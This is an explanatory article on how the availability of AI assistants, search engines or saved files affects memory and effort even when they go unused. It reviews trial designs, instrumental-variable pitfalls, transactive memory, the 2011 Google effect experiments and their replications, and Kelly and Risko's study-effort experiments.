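# How having an AI tool available changes thinking even when it is not consulted

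## What it means for an unused tool to change thinking

People think differently when they know help is available, and some of the difference may arise even if they never use it. Psychologists have studied this mostly with written lists, search engines and phones, but the same question has applied to AI assistants since chatbots came into everyday use. Here, availability means that a person knows they can use a tool now or later, whether or not they do. Consultation means asking the tool or reading its output.

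A student might read a chapter on gene editing for an assignment, knowing that she can ask a chatbot about it while she writes. The assignment turns out easier than she feared, so she writes it from memory and never opens the chatbot. But she may have read the chapter faster, or skipped a hard paragraph, because she knew she could ask about it later. If so, having the chatbot available changed her thinking even though she never used it.

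An unused tool could change thinking in several ways, which need separate tests. People may commit less to memory when they expect to look something up, which is the claim behind the Google effect, and they may study less when they expect to have their own notes. A phone within reach may take up attention even while its owner ignores it. People who could check an answer may become less willing to give one unchecked. People who can find information easily may mistake it for their own knowledge. People may also put less effort into a hard task when they could hand it over, even if they end up doing it themselves.

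Much of the relevant research is about cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task needs. *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* (Meyerhoff, Grinschgl and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a phone reminder for a doctor's appointment. The paper uses a definition from the psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert that requires a physical action, so by that definition the student with the unopened chatbot has offloaded nothing. At most, she has read like someone who meant to offload later. When people habitually rely on outside help, researchers speak of transactive memory, a shared system in which each member remembers some things and remembers who knows the rest.

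Metacognition is a person's judgments about their own knowledge, memory and performance. Having an AI tool available may distort these judgments, which in turn influence who uses the tool.

Most of the experimental results are given as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. If one group averages 70 on a test and another 65, with a standard deviation of 10, then d is 0.5. Experiments that test the same people under both conditions often divide by the standard deviation of the differences between each person's two scores instead, so their d values are not exactly comparable with those from separate groups.

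### Five situations

Studies of AI assistants put people in at least five situations, which are easy to run together.

- There is no tool. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, forbade one group of undergraduates to use AI while they learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it.
- The tool is available but unused. Another group in the same experiment had a logged-in ChatGPT account open in a browser tab, and about a third of them never typed anything into it.
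- Output appears without anyone asking for it. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which customer service agents saw a box with a suggested diagnosis and a suggested solution during their chats.
- The person consults the tool.
- The tool disappears after use. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, let people work through twelve fraction problems with an assistant in a sidebar, then removed it without warning for three more.

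Some of these cases look alike to an observer. In the Alibaba trial, 17.9 per cent of the agents with access never sent a suggestion, edited or unedited. They resemble the students who left the browser tab untouched, but they may well have read the suggestions, and reading output counts as consultation. Removing the tool after use is a different case, because having had help with the first twelve problems affects what people do on the last three.

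An available but unused tool is hard to study, partly because people who have a tool tend to try it. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports that in a trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, over 90 per cent of the workers with access used it at least once, though many did not use it regularly. Some workers in the control group got licences anyway.

Availability is also a matter of what a person believes, and an experimenter cannot easily remove that belief. Contractor and Reyes ran their study at Middlebury College, an American college where more than 80 per cent of students had already taken up AI. A student there who may not use ChatGPT for the next 35 minutes still knows that they can use it again that evening. The "no tool" group in such a study is without the tool only for the length of the task.

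Timing is a further complication. Someone who first asks a chatbot a question twenty minutes into a task has spent those twenty minutes with the tool available but unused, yet the records will show that person as a user.

### What an access effect is made of

Most trials of AI assistants randomise access: chance decides who gets the tool, and the people who get it use it as they please. The access effect is the average difference between everyone with the tool and everyone without it, counting users and non-users together. (Trial papers usually call it the intention-to-treat effect.) It splits into two parts:

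access effect = (share who ask × effect on askers) + (share who do not ask × effect on non-askers)

"Askers" are the people who would ask the tool if they had it. Because assignment to the groups was random, the control group contains about the same share of askers, though nobody can identify them. The "effect" on each kind of person is the total difference that getting the tool makes to their result.

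Suppose that 60 of every 100 students consult the tool, and that access to it raises the average test score by 3 points out of 100. Very different effects on individual students could produce that average gain. The numbers below are invented.

| | Effect on askers (60%) | Effect on non-askers (40%) | Access effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-askers unaffected | +5 | 0 | 3.0 + 0 = +3 |
| Availability harms non-askers | +7 | −3 | 4.2 − 1.2 = +3 |
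| Availability helps non-askers | +3 | +3 | 1.8 + 1.2 = +3 |

In the middle row, the non-askers might have skimmed the chapter because they expected help that they then did not seek. In the bottom row, they might have worked more calmly because they knew help was available. The average and the share of askers are not enough to tell the rows apart.

Even the result in the top row would not rule out an effect of availability. The askers' gain of 5 points could combine a gain of 8 from the chatbot's explanations with a loss of 3 from careless reading before the first question. Splitting people into askers and non-askers does not isolate the effect of availability, because availability affects both groups.

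### Why non-askers are a poor comparison

Comparing the people who had the tool but never asked it anything with the whole control group is misleading, because people decide for themselves whether to ask, and those who don't may have scored differently anyway. Suppose, for the middle row of the table, that without any tool the askers would average 60 points and the non-askers 75. The control group contains both kinds of people and averages 66. In the group with access, the non-askers lose 3 points and average 72. Because this is 6 points above the control group's average, the tool seems to have helped them, although it lowered their average by 3 points.

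Real trials show this kind of sorting, but its direction varies. In *Generative AI in Action*, agents in the lowest fifth by earlier performance used a suggestion in 39 per cent of their chats, against 18 per cent for the highest fifth, so the agents who used suggestions less tended to be the better ones. Among the students in Contractor and Reyes, grades were not significantly linked to ChatGPT use, and the best predictor was frequent earlier use of AI. In one experiment by Liu and colleagues, the 12 per cent who said they had not used the assistant later outscored the control group, though Liu and colleagues note that this comparison is not necessarily causal.

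Research on offloading without AI suggests that it would be hard to measure in advance how inclined people are to consult a tool and then adjust for it. Meyerhoff and colleagues gave 65 students two tasks in which they could rely less on memory. In one, they could place objects on a screen as reminders, and in the other, they could look back at a pattern they were copying. Each student's habits were stable from one day to the next within a task, but how much a student offloaded in one task was unrelated to how much they offloaded in the other, so there seems to be no general tendency to measure. In both tasks, offloading was related to scores on a separate test of short-term memory, which means that people who offload differ in an ability that could itself affect the outcome.

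*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) groups learning experiments by what they randomise. Some randomise the interface itself, such as whether the assistant supplies answers or hints. Others randomise only access to the assistant and observe how people use it. Fan cautions against reading too much into the second group because stronger or more motivated learners may choose better ways of using AI, so patterns of use may correlate with later results for reasons unrelated to the tool.

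### The usual estimate of the effect of use

Economists have a standard method, called instrumental variables, for estimating the effect of use from the effect of access without comparing users with non-users. A random offer of access serves as the "instrument" that shifts use. In Contractor and Reyes's study, access raised scores on a knowledge test by 6.7 percentage points and the share of students using ChatGPT by 67.3 points. If the whole gain came from the students who used it because they were allowed to, their average gain was 6.7 divided by 0.673, or 10.0 points. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* likewise estimates the effect of Copilot on the workers who took it up because they were offered it.

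The calculation is right only if the offer has no effect on people whose use it does not change. *Reading and conducting instrumental variable studies*, a methods guide, makes the general point that access must not directly affect the outcome, a condition economists call the exclusion restriction. In a study of availability, assuming this means assuming the answer to the question being studied. For all three rows of the table above, the method estimates the effect on askers as 3 divided by 0.6, or 5 points. The true effect on askers is 5 in the top row, 7 in the middle row and 3 in the bottom row. The error equals the effect on non-askers multiplied by the ratio of non-askers to askers, so a given effect on non-askers produces a larger error when fewer people ask.

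The assumption that assignment affects people only through the treatment itself is easier to accept in a placebo-controlled drug trial, because patients do not know which pill they have. *Mendelian randomization with a binary exposure variable* lists as exceptions trials in which the blinding has failed or there is a placebo effect. A trial of access to an AI assistant has no blinding. Everyone with the tool knows they have it, and that knowledge itself might change how they read or how hard they try.

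Jones (2015), in *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models*, describes the same difficulty in economics. Researchers might use a law requiring teenagers to stay in school to estimate how an extra year of schooling affects earnings. Some teenagers drop out with or without the law. Their schooling is the same either way, but under the law they may spend time and effort avoiding getting caught, which may lower their earnings. Similarly, access to a chatbot may change a student's behaviour even if she never opens it. The resulting error may not be small. In a rough calculation about tuition subsidies, Jones finds that correcting for the subsidy's effect on people who would go to college anyway raises an estimated return to college from 0.22 to 0.32.

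*Generative AI in Action* tests the assumption by comparing how results changed after the trial began for agents who never used a suggestion and for the control group. It reports no significant effect and takes this as support. The support is fairly good for one outcome, the time needed to identify a customer's problem. Access cut that time by 7.9 per cent overall, while the never-users' estimate is close to zero, with a margin of error too narrow to include a cut of that size. The test is weak for customer ratings, where the result is compatible with never-users having gained as much as anybody else. Their estimated gain was 0.039 points on a five-point scale, almost the same as the 0.042 for everyone with access, and the margin of error runs from a small loss to a gain of about 0.1.

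### Designs that isolate availability

One way to study the effect of an unused tool is to promise people a tool and withdraw it before they can use it. Kelly, Karimjee and colleagues (2025), in *Does expecting external memory support cost recognition memory?*, ran five experiments this way. In the first, students saw thirty words one at a time, wrote each on a list, and then took a test in which they had to tell those words from thirty new ones. On the first three trials they had the list during the test, as promised, so that they came to trust it would be there. On the last two trials nobody had the list during the test. The experimenters warned the students before one of these trials and let them expect the list on the other. Half the students had the trial without a warning first, and the rest had it second.

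On both final trials, the students wrote a list in the same way and took the test without help, so a difference between the trials should reflect what they expected while they were studying. Self-selection can't explain the difference, because each student was in both conditions and nobody could consult anything. Students in such experiments remember less when they expect to have the list during the test. The effect is large (d of 0.80 or more) when they have to recall the words from memory, but only about 0.3 when they have to recognise them.

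One limit of the plan is that it depends on deceiving people, and a participant who has noticed the deception once may not believe the next promise. Kelly and colleagues dealt with this by announcing at the start that exactly one trial would be without the list, so students who met the broken promise first had only an openly unaided trial left. Another limit is that the students' trust came from using their lists on three earlier trials, so their expectation depended on past consultation even though they did not consult the list on the trial being tested.

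The design also measures something slightly different from the effect on non-askers in the formula above. Withdrawing the list forces everyone to be a non-asker, so the average includes people who would have gone straight to it. They probably rely on the promise of help more than people who would have left the list alone. The result is good evidence that expecting help can change how people study, but it may overestimate the effect on a student who had the chatbot all along and never wanted it.

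The other approach leaves the tool in place and measures what people do before their first query. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study part of an economics textbook. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some got it after ten minutes, and some had only the text. Students with the tutor open from the start read for 5.7 minutes on average before messaging it, and those who had to wait sent their first question after about 11.2 minutes.

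These figures show that students with a tutor available did not abandon the text at once. They are weaker evidence about how hard the students were reading, because the time before a first question doesn't measure how much they took in. A cleaner comparison would use a fixed period that ends before anyone can ask a question, and the delayed group comes close to providing one. For the first ten minutes, those students read the same text as the control group, without a tutor, after instructions written for their own condition. A test at minute ten would have compared students waiting for an AI tutor with students who expected none. Fischer and colleagues instead tested everyone at the end of the session, when the delayed group had already had the tutor for fifteen minutes.

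## Transactive memory and the Google effect

The idea of the Google effect grew out of the theory of transactive memory, which the psychologist Daniel Wegner proposed in the 1980s to explain how couples and teams divide the work of remembering.

In Wegner's account, people begin by learning who knows what. In a couple, for example, Anna might learn that Tom knows about the car because he likes cars, because they agreed that he would, or only because he took it to the garage last time. She doesn't need to know much about the car herself, as long as she has an entry in a kind of mental directory listing Tom as the person to ask.

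New information then goes to whoever is responsible for the subject. When the garage rings to say the brakes need replacing by March, Anna tells Tom and makes little effort to remember the date. When she needs it later, she uses the directory to work out that Tom should know, and asks him before trying very hard to remember it herself. The system can fail at any of these points. For example, if Tom only half listens because he assumes Anna has written the date down, neither of them has it.

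Only the question to Tom counts as consultation. Anna made less effort to remember the date as soon as she passed it on, and would have done so even if the brakes had never come up again. The theory therefore predicts an effect of availability, in which people remember less of what they believe somebody else is remembering for them.

Wegner, Ralph Erber and Paula Raymond tested the theory in 1991 with 118 people who had been dating someone for at least three months. Some did a memory task with their own partner and others with a stranger of the opposite sex from another couple. Each pair studied the same material together without communicating, and then each person took the memory test alone. In some pairs, the experimenters assigned each person different topics to remember, such as food for one and history for the other. They did not mention dividing the topics to the remaining pairs.

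Without instructions, the real couples remembered more than the pairs of strangers, but when the experimenters assigned each partner subjects to remember, the couples did worse. Wegner and his co-authors took this to mean that the couples already had a division of labour, which helped when they could follow it and interfered when the experimenters imposed another. The couples' advantage has a simpler explanation, since partners who happen to know about different things would remember more between them even without thinking about each other. Their disadvantage is harder to explain this way, because an arbitrary assignment should suit strangers no better than couples. Since nobody could talk, the difference had to come from what people knew about their partner, which makes this an early experiment on the effect of help that is available but not used.

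### The internet as a partner

Adrian Ward, a psychologist who was Wegner's doctoral student, has argued that the internet now does for people what Tom does for Anna. It covers more subjects than any spouse, is nearly always available, and provides answers at once. "Why put it in my head, when I have a smartphone in my pocket", he asked in a 2025 Nature feature, adding that a search is sometimes faster than one's own memory. On this view, people need only one directory entry for most subjects and can stop memorizing a great deal of information.

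The obvious objection is that the internet does not share the work of remembering as a partner does. Tom takes in the date of the brake repair because he knows that the car is his job and that Anna is relying on him. A search engine does not detect that Anna has learned something new, keep it for her, or divide subjects with her according to what each of them is good at. She can find general facts about brakes online, but the date of the repair will be there only if she puts it there herself. The web therefore seems more like a very good library, and readers do not form a memory system, in Wegner's sense, with a library.

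This objection is stronger against the name than against the prediction. Anna may store less information in her own memory if she expects to be able to get it back, whether from a husband, a website or the back of an envelope. So evidence that people remember less of what a computer has saved doesn't show that the computer is a partner. *Has the Internet become an external hard drive for the brain?* (Jarrett, 2011) made the point when the first experiments came out that trivia written in a notebook or told to a friend might have given similar results.

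The objection is weaker on personal matters when an AI assistant keeps a memory of its user. If Anna mentions the brakes to such an assistant in January, it may store the date without her asking and bring it up in February when she plans a long drive. It has then taken in new information and returned it at a useful moment, which a search engine did not do. The objection still has some force, because Anna often cannot tell which of her remarks the assistant has stored, so her directory is unreliable, and because there has been no agreement like Tom's to look after the car. For general knowledge, the assistant's memory makes little difference, since it can tell her how brakes work whether or not it remembers who she is.

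### Four experiments from 2011

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Wegner published the four experiments behind the Google effect in *Science* in 2011. The experiments tested three parts of the theory: whether people think of a computer when they lack an answer, whether they commit less to memory when a computer is storing the information, and whether they remember where it was stored. One experiment tested the first part and two tested each of the others, with one experiment covering both.

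Experiment 1 adapted the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word while trying to ignore its meaning. People tend to respond more slowly when the word is already on their mind. Harvard undergraduates answered one block of 16 easy yes/no trivia questions and one block of 16 hard ones. After each block, they pressed a key to show whether each of a series of words was blue or red, while holding a six-digit number in mind. Some of the words related to computers (Google, modem, browser) and others did not (piano, hammer, Nike).

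After hard questions, students took an average of 712 milliseconds to respond to computer words and 591 to other words, a gap of 121 milliseconds. After easy questions, the gap was 44 milliseconds. The average response time for the search engines Google and Yahoo rose from 638 milliseconds after easy questions to 818 after hard ones, while the average for the brands Target and Nike rose only from 584 to 614. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner concluded that not knowing an answer makes people think of looking it up.

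**Experiment 2** tested the Google effect itself. Sixty people read 40 trivia statements, such as that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed each into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. Within each half, the experimenters asked only some people to try to remember the statements. Everyone then wrote down as many as they could remember.

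| | Expected the statements to be saved | Expected them to be erased |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to remember | 19% recalled | 29% recalled |
| Not asked | 22% recalled | 31% recalled |

People who expected the computer to keep the statements recalled about eight of the 40, compared with about twelve for those who expected to lose them. Asking people to remember the statements made no significant difference. The size of the effect of expecting the computer to keep them is uncertain because the published statistics are inconsistent. If the four groups were of equal size, the averages and standard deviations in the paper imply an F value (which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them) of about 10, but the paper gives 2.80. The effect size, d, would be about 1.4 based on the standard deviations but about 0.7 based on the reported F value.

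The experiment also had no group that was told nothing about what would happen to the statements, so it can't show whether people tried less because they expected the statements to be saved or tried harder because they expected them to be erased. That difference matters a good deal for judging how a chatbot affects ordinary reading.

**Experiment 3** tested recognition instead of recall. Each of 28 people typed 30 statements. After each one, the screen displayed a message that the computer had saved the entry, saved it in a particular folder with a bland name such as FACTS or ITEMS, or erased it. Each message followed ten of the statements. In a practice trial, everyone had been able to open the folders during a memory test, so they had reason to expect the same again. They then saw all 30 statements, half of them with a name or date altered, and had to say whether each was exactly what they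 had read. They were right about 93 per cent of the erased statements, 88 per cent of those saved without a folder and 85 per cent of those saved in one. The advantage for erased statements was, on average, less than one statement out of ten.

The same people also had to say whether the computer had saved or erased each statement. They were right for 61 to 66 per cent of the saved statements and 51 per cent of the erased ones, which Sparrow, Liu and Wegner interpreted as better memory for whether something is still available. The evidence is thin because the computer had saved two thirds of the statements, so people who weren't sure had good reason to answer "saved". That would raise their score on saved statements even if they remembered them no better. People chose the correct folder for only 23 per cent of the statements in folders, when guessing would have given them around 14 per cent.

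Experiment 4 seemed to show the opposite. Thirty-two people typed statements, all of which were saved in folders. They had ten minutes to write down the statements, and recalled 23 per cent. When then asked about each one, for example "What folder was the statement about the ostrich saved in?", they named the right folder 49 per cent of the time. This finding is behind the popular claim that people now remember where to find information better than the information itself. But Sparrow, Liu and Wegner acknowledged that only the folder test included a hint. There were also only five folder names to remember.

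They put more weight on how often people remembered a statement, its folder, or both. People recalled both for 17 per cent of the statements, only the statement for 11 per cent, only the folder for 30 per cent, and neither for 38 per cent. From the 30 per cent they concluded that people remember where something is when they have forgotten what it is, and Jarrett likewise reported that people were more likely to remember the location of statements they had failed to recall. But people failed to recall far more statements than they recalled, so they had many more chances to remember only the folder. They knew the folder for 17 of every 28 statements they recalled (61 per cent), compared with 30 of every 68 they did not (44 per cent). On these averages, people were more likely to know where a statement was if they also recalled it, and there is no sign that one kind of memory replaced the other.

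Nobody in any of the four experiments searched the internet. People typed trivia into a laboratory computer and believed the message they saw about it. This design is well suited to studying the effect of an unused store of information, because nobody could consult it in the final tests, but it is weaker for studying the effect of Google, since a search engine holds facts that its user never typed in and may never have read.

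### The colour-naming result fails

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments that the two journals published between 2010 and 2015. When a paper reported several experiments, they chose the first one with a significant result. For the Google effect paper, that was the colour-naming experiment, so they did not repeat the three memory experiments.

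The replication tested whether people respond more slowly to computer words than to other words after hard questions. It measured the effect as a correlation, r, which is 0 when there is no effect and at most 1. The original study found an r of 0.368. With 104 participants, the replication found 0.110, which was not significant, so the researchers recruited more people, as they had planned to do in that case. With 234 participants, r was 0.050, about a seventh of the original and again not significant. Other researchers who bet on the outcome beforehand had put the chance of success at about 51 per cent. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) reported that eight of the project's 21 findings failed to replicate.

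Of the 21 papers, this was the only one whose authors had not shared their materials. They did not answer requests for the software or comment on the replication plan, and Wegner, the senior author, had died in 2013. The replicators wrote their own program from the published description. After they had finished, they heard from the original team and learned that the two procedures differed. In 2011, participants had to hold a new six-digit number in mind for each colour word, whereas the replicators used one number for a whole block of words. The replicators also showed 48 words per block instead of 24 and left wrong key presses out of the analysis.

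The last two differences don't explain the failure, because the result stayed the same when Camerer and colleagues analysed only the first 24 words or put the wrong key presses back in. They thought it implausible that the numbers mattered but could not rule it out. The original team also told them that the 2011 experiment had tested 69 people, not the 46 that the paper reported. Because the replicators had used the wrong figure to set their sample size, they had about an 81 per cent chance of detecting an effect half the original size, instead of the 90 per cent they had aimed for.

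In a 2018 reply, Sparrow objected to using a single number per block and to showing the same words repeatedly, and she pointed out that the original data dated from 2006. Some of her words, such as Altavista, Lycos and Netscape, meant little to anyone by the time of the replication. She recommended that researchers use new words, mostly about phones, and first test whether people connect them with the subject.

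The psychologist Guido Hesselmann then repeated the experiment with most of these changes. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”* (Hesselmann, 2020) used a set of German words that included WLAN, Spotify and Whatsapp. A separate group of 31 people had confirmed that they associated the computer words with the internet and the others not at all. Each word appeared only once, after a new six-digit number. The students running the study tested 117 people, many of them friends and relatives. The main analysis covers the 89 aged 44 or younger, an age limit that was not in the registered plan.

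Hesselmann looked for a more specific pattern than Camerer and colleagues had. People may respond more slowly to computer words simply because those words are rarer in print and so take longer to read, but a larger gap after hard questions than after easy ones would suggest that the trivia played a role. Instead, the gap was larger after easy questions, when people took 901 milliseconds for computer words and 830 for the others, than after hard questions, when they took 821 and 825. A Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no effect by about 5 to 1, and by about 9 to 1 when he included all 117 people. When he left out unusually slow and fast responses, the difference was in the predicted direction but small and not significant.

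Response times in this experiment varied greatly from person to person, so it could have missed a small effect, and Hesselmann says that the study is not a definite answer. He also gives reasons to doubt the original result. The comparison of Google and Yahoo with Target and Nike uses only four of the 24 words, the original paper does not explain why those four were chosen, and each student saw each of them only once per block. When researchers can choose words after seeing the data, chance differences can easily look meaningful. Shaw (2022), in *No evidence for priming computer terms and question difficulty on the 'Google effect'*, reports another replication that did not find the effect.

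It is easy to overstate what the failures mean for the Google effect as a whole. FORRT's *Google Effects on Memory*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the 2011 paper with one replication, which failed. A reader could think that the memory results had failed too, but the study cited there never tested them. The memory results also do not depend on the result that failed. In Hesselmann's study, 73 per cent of those who answered a question about searching said they would look up a hard trivia question online. People can know that they would search, and store less as a result, even if the word "Google" does not slow their responses.

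### Saving holds up when people trust it

The result about saved and erased statements has held up better. Schooler and Storm (2021) tried to replicate it in *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information* because of doubts about the 2011 paper. In their first experiment, people remembered saved information less well if they had first been through a practice phase that showed saving to be reliable. Without the practice, there was no sign of the effect.

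This fits the theory well. Anna stops remembering the dates of car repairs once Tom has shown that he can remember them. Similarly, having once opened a saved file gives people more reason to trust the computer than a stranger's assurance that it was saved. Kelly and colleagues built up the same kind of trust before they took away their students' lists.

McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated*, however, questions why a practice run should have become necessary when the 2011 study found the effect without one. Experiment 2 did find it without practice, although Experiment 3 included a practice trial. Perhaps participants in the original study were more willing to believe a message on a laboratory screen, or perhaps the effect without practice was never as large as it appeared in a sample of 60. The evidence doesn't decide between these explanations, but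 in either case the message alone does not reliably produce the effect.

In a much smaller study, *Internet use, users, and cognition*, Nagam (2023) retested both the saving result and the folder result. Nagam gave 20 middle-school pupils a form with thirty trivia statements, half labelled "Will Be Saved" and half "Will Be Erased". Pupils who were told to remember the statements recalled 24 per cent of the erased ones and 15 per cent of the saved ones, while the others recalled 26 and 13 per cent. These figures are close to the 2011 ones, but they are weak evidence. Nagam used one-tailed tests, which check for a difference in only one direction, and neither difference would have been significant in the usual two-tailed test. The pupils also had all thirty statements in front of them for ten minutes, so they could have chosen to study the ones they were about to lose, which is somewhat different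 from storing less of what they read.

To retest the folder result, Nagam gave a hint in both tests, which removed the main flaw in Experiment 4. A pupil might have to enter the statement about lightning and say which folder it was in. The 22 pupils recalled 35 per cent of the folders and 31 per cent of the statements, which is not a significant difference. They could have got a fifth of the folders right by guessing, since there were five possible answers. A sample of 22 can't rule out an advantage for folders, but the gap shrank from 26 percentage points in the original to under five, so the missing hint seems to have produced much of the original gap.

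The order of the questions also made a difference. Pupils recalled the statement in about 16 per cent of cases when they had to name the folder first, and in about 45 per cent when the statement question came first. Nagam suggests that retrieving a location removes the need to retrieve the information. The sample is very small and each pupil had different statements in the two orders, so this is at best a lead to test with more participants.

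Related work has moved from typed statements to pictures. *Digital amnesia: The aftermath of a screenshot* reports that people remembered artworks considerably less well after taking a screenshot of them than after just viewing them. This is consistent with the findings for typed statements, but the act of taking a screenshot may itself draw attention away from the picture. Studies in which a computer saves statements automatically give clearer evidence about how expecting information to be saved affects memory.

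### What people gain when they save something

If people remember less of what is stored safely elsewhere, they may have more room for other things. Benjamin Storm, who co-authored the 2021 replication, tested this with Sean Stone in 2015. Students studied a list of words in one computer file, either saved the file or closed it without saving, and then studied a second file. They remembered more of the second file when they had saved the first.

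The students learned the second file without reopening the first, so this is also an effect of availability, here a helpful one. A second experiment with 48 students found the benefit again. The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* reports that students in that experiment who were told the saved file might not be there later did no better on the second file than if they had not saved the first. Scientific American adds that there was no benefit when the first file held only two words instead of the usual eight. Two words are easy to keep in mind and hardly compete with new ones, so saving them frees little memory.

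That pattern suggests that students who trusted the file stopped keeping its contents in mind, so the contents interfered less with what came next. Satisfaction at having saved one's work is a less likely explanation, since people would presumably feel the same about saving a short file. *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021) found the benefit again in three experiments. It held when the instructions changed and applied to learned movements as well as words, and there were signs that people took in the second set of material better after saving the first. In the third experiment, people also remembered less of the verbal material they had saved.

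The gain and the loss therefore seem to have the same cause. Whether saving helps overall depends on what people do with the spare capacity and whether the file is available when they need it. A student who relies on a chatbot for a chapter's definitions may understand its argument better as a result. None of these experiments shows that she will, because their participants had a second list to learn, and a reader with a chatbot may well not put the spare capacity to use.

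### The 2024 meta-analysis

Gong and Yang's meta-analysis, *Google effects on memory* (2024), averages the results of many studies of what they call "intensive Internet search behavior". Unlike the experiments above, it concerns a habit of consultation. An experimenter can tell a random half of a group that a computer will save what they type, but can hardly assign people at random to have spent years searching for everything.

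Studies of such habits therefore tend to be correlational, and they have the same weakness as comparisons between people who ask a chatbot and people who don't. Poor memory may lead people to search more. Averaging many correlations makes the estimate more precise but no more causal. An average that includes both correlations and experiments is even harder to interpret, because the reader cannot tell whether random assignment or existing habits produced it. Only experiments that randomise what people expect can test whether an unused store of information lowers memory.

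Gong and Yang define the Google effect broadly, as people relying on the internet for knowledge instead of remembering it, and say in their introduction that people now forget markedly faster than they used to. The experiments on saving can't support that claim, because they compare memory under two conditions on one afternoon, not across generations. Researchers who spoke to Nature saw no convincing evidence that digital technology has harmed memory in general, though they accepted that it affects particular tasks, such as remembering a route.

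### Where each claim stands

| Claim | First evidence | Later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Hard questions bring computers to mind | 2011, Experiment 1 | Failed in Camerer and colleagues, Hesselmann and Shaw |
| People remember less of what they expect a computer to keep | 2011, Experiments 2 and 3 | Held in Schooler and Storm after practice with saving, not without it; weak support from Nagam |
| People remember whether something is still available | 2011, Experiment 3 | Apparently no direct retest |
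| People remember the place better than the fact | 2011, Experiment 4 | No significant difference in Nagam once both tests had hints |
| Saving one thing helps people learn the next | Storm and Stone, 2015 | Held in three later experiments |

The second and last rows have the best support, and both depend on people believing that they will get the saved material back. The effect could be stronger outside the laboratory, because someone who has used a search engine or a chatbot every day for years has had far more practice than any experiment provides. But that person also knows that the tool can supply most facts at any time, including those in a book they have not opened yet, and nobody tells them which facts have been saved and which erased. Experiments comparing saved with erased items can't show whether people under those conditions store less of everything in memory or read as they always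 did.

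## Learning less when a record is expected

People remember less of what they trust a computer to keep, and the obvious explanation is that they try less hard to learn it. Evan Risko, Megan Kelly and colleagues at the University of Waterloo call this explanation the study-effort hypothesis and have tested it in many experiments with word lists.

Memorising is work. Someone who wants to hold on to twenty words has to repeat them, picture them or link them in a story, and the work pays off only if she later has to do without the list. One way to put this is that she should make the effort if

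(1 − s) × V × g > c

Here s is the chance that the record will be there when she needs it, V is what recalling a word is worth to her, g is how much the effort raises her chance of recalling it, and c is the burden of making the effort. If the record is there, she can read the word, so the effort helps her only when the record is missing, which has probability 1 − s.

Suppose V is 10, g is 0.2 and c is 1. With no record at all, the effort is worth 10 × 0.2 = 2, which is twice c. If there is a one in four chance of having the record, the effort is worth 1.5. At s = 0.5 it is worth 1, the same as c, and above that it is no longer worthwhile. The numbers are invented and the rule is only an illustration, since nobody does this sum while reading. The rule simplifies the cost-benefit theories of mental effort that the Waterloo researchers draw on.

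The rule implies that people should study harder when they are more likely to need their own memory. In 1998, John Dunlosky and Keith Thiede tested this by varying the chance that an item would appear in a test. People spent longer on items with a 90 per cent chance than on those with a 50 or 10 per cent chance, and remembered them better. The rule also implies that expecting a record should harm memory most where effort makes a large difference (where g is high), and have little effect on what people remember without trying.

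### Measuring the effort

Kelly and Risko (2022), in *Study effort and the memory cost of external store availability*, measured how hard people studied when they expected a record. They ran an online experiment with 90 people and repeated it with 110. Each person saw twenty words one at a time, typed each word into a list on the screen, and moved on when ready. Fifteen seconds after the list disappeared, they typed all the words they could. On the first three trials they could see the list again during the test, and they reproduced 97 or 98 per cent of the words. On the fourth trial nobody had the list. Half the people learned this before studying and the other half only at the test.

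In the first experiment, people who expected the list recalled 24 per cent of the words, and people who had been warned recalled 47 per cent. In the second, they recalled 26 and 43 per cent. These effects are large (d = 1.10 and 0.71), a difference of three to five words out of twenty.

The warning also changed how people studied. In the first experiment, 82 per cent of those who got it said afterwards that they had used some strategy to remember the words, such as making up a sentence or story that linked them, compared with 40 per cent of those who expected the list. In the second, the figures were 55 and 27 per cent. People who got the warning also spent longer on each word than on the previous trial, by about 0.8 seconds in the first experiment and about 0.5 seconds in the second, while people who expected the list kept to about the same pace.

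So the difference in study time came from people working harder once they knew they would lose the list. These figures don't quite settle whether a record makes people try less or its absence makes them try more, which the experiments on saved and erased statements also left open. People had a list in the earlier trials too, so those trials show how they study with a record, and nobody in the experiment studied without ever having had one. A student who always has a chatbot within reach is probably more like the people who expected the list, because she usually reads with help available and works harder when she faces an exam without it.

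### Effort explains only part of the loss

Kelly and Risko then estimated how much of the gap in recall was due to effort. They used mediation analysis, which compares the effect of the warning before and after adjusting for a measure of how people studied. If the adjustment shrinks the effect by a quarter, then effort, as measured, accounts for about a quarter of the effect.

The change in study time between the third and fourth trials accounted for 21 per cent of the effect in one experiment and 27 per cent in the other. Whether people reported a strategy accounted for 45 and 37 per cent, respectively. These shares come from separate analyses and may overlap, so together they leave at least about a third of the effect unexplained.

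The percentages are rough and could be too low or too high. They could be too low because everyone had to type every word, which set a minimum on study time and may have hidden some of the slacking. Asking people about strategies also misses any effort they did not notice or had forgotten. The percentages could be too high because the question about strategies came after the memory test, so people who had just done well may have concluded that they must have used one. Strategies were also not assigned at random. People with good memories may be more likely to use them, in which case some of the effect attributed to strategies would be due to good memory.

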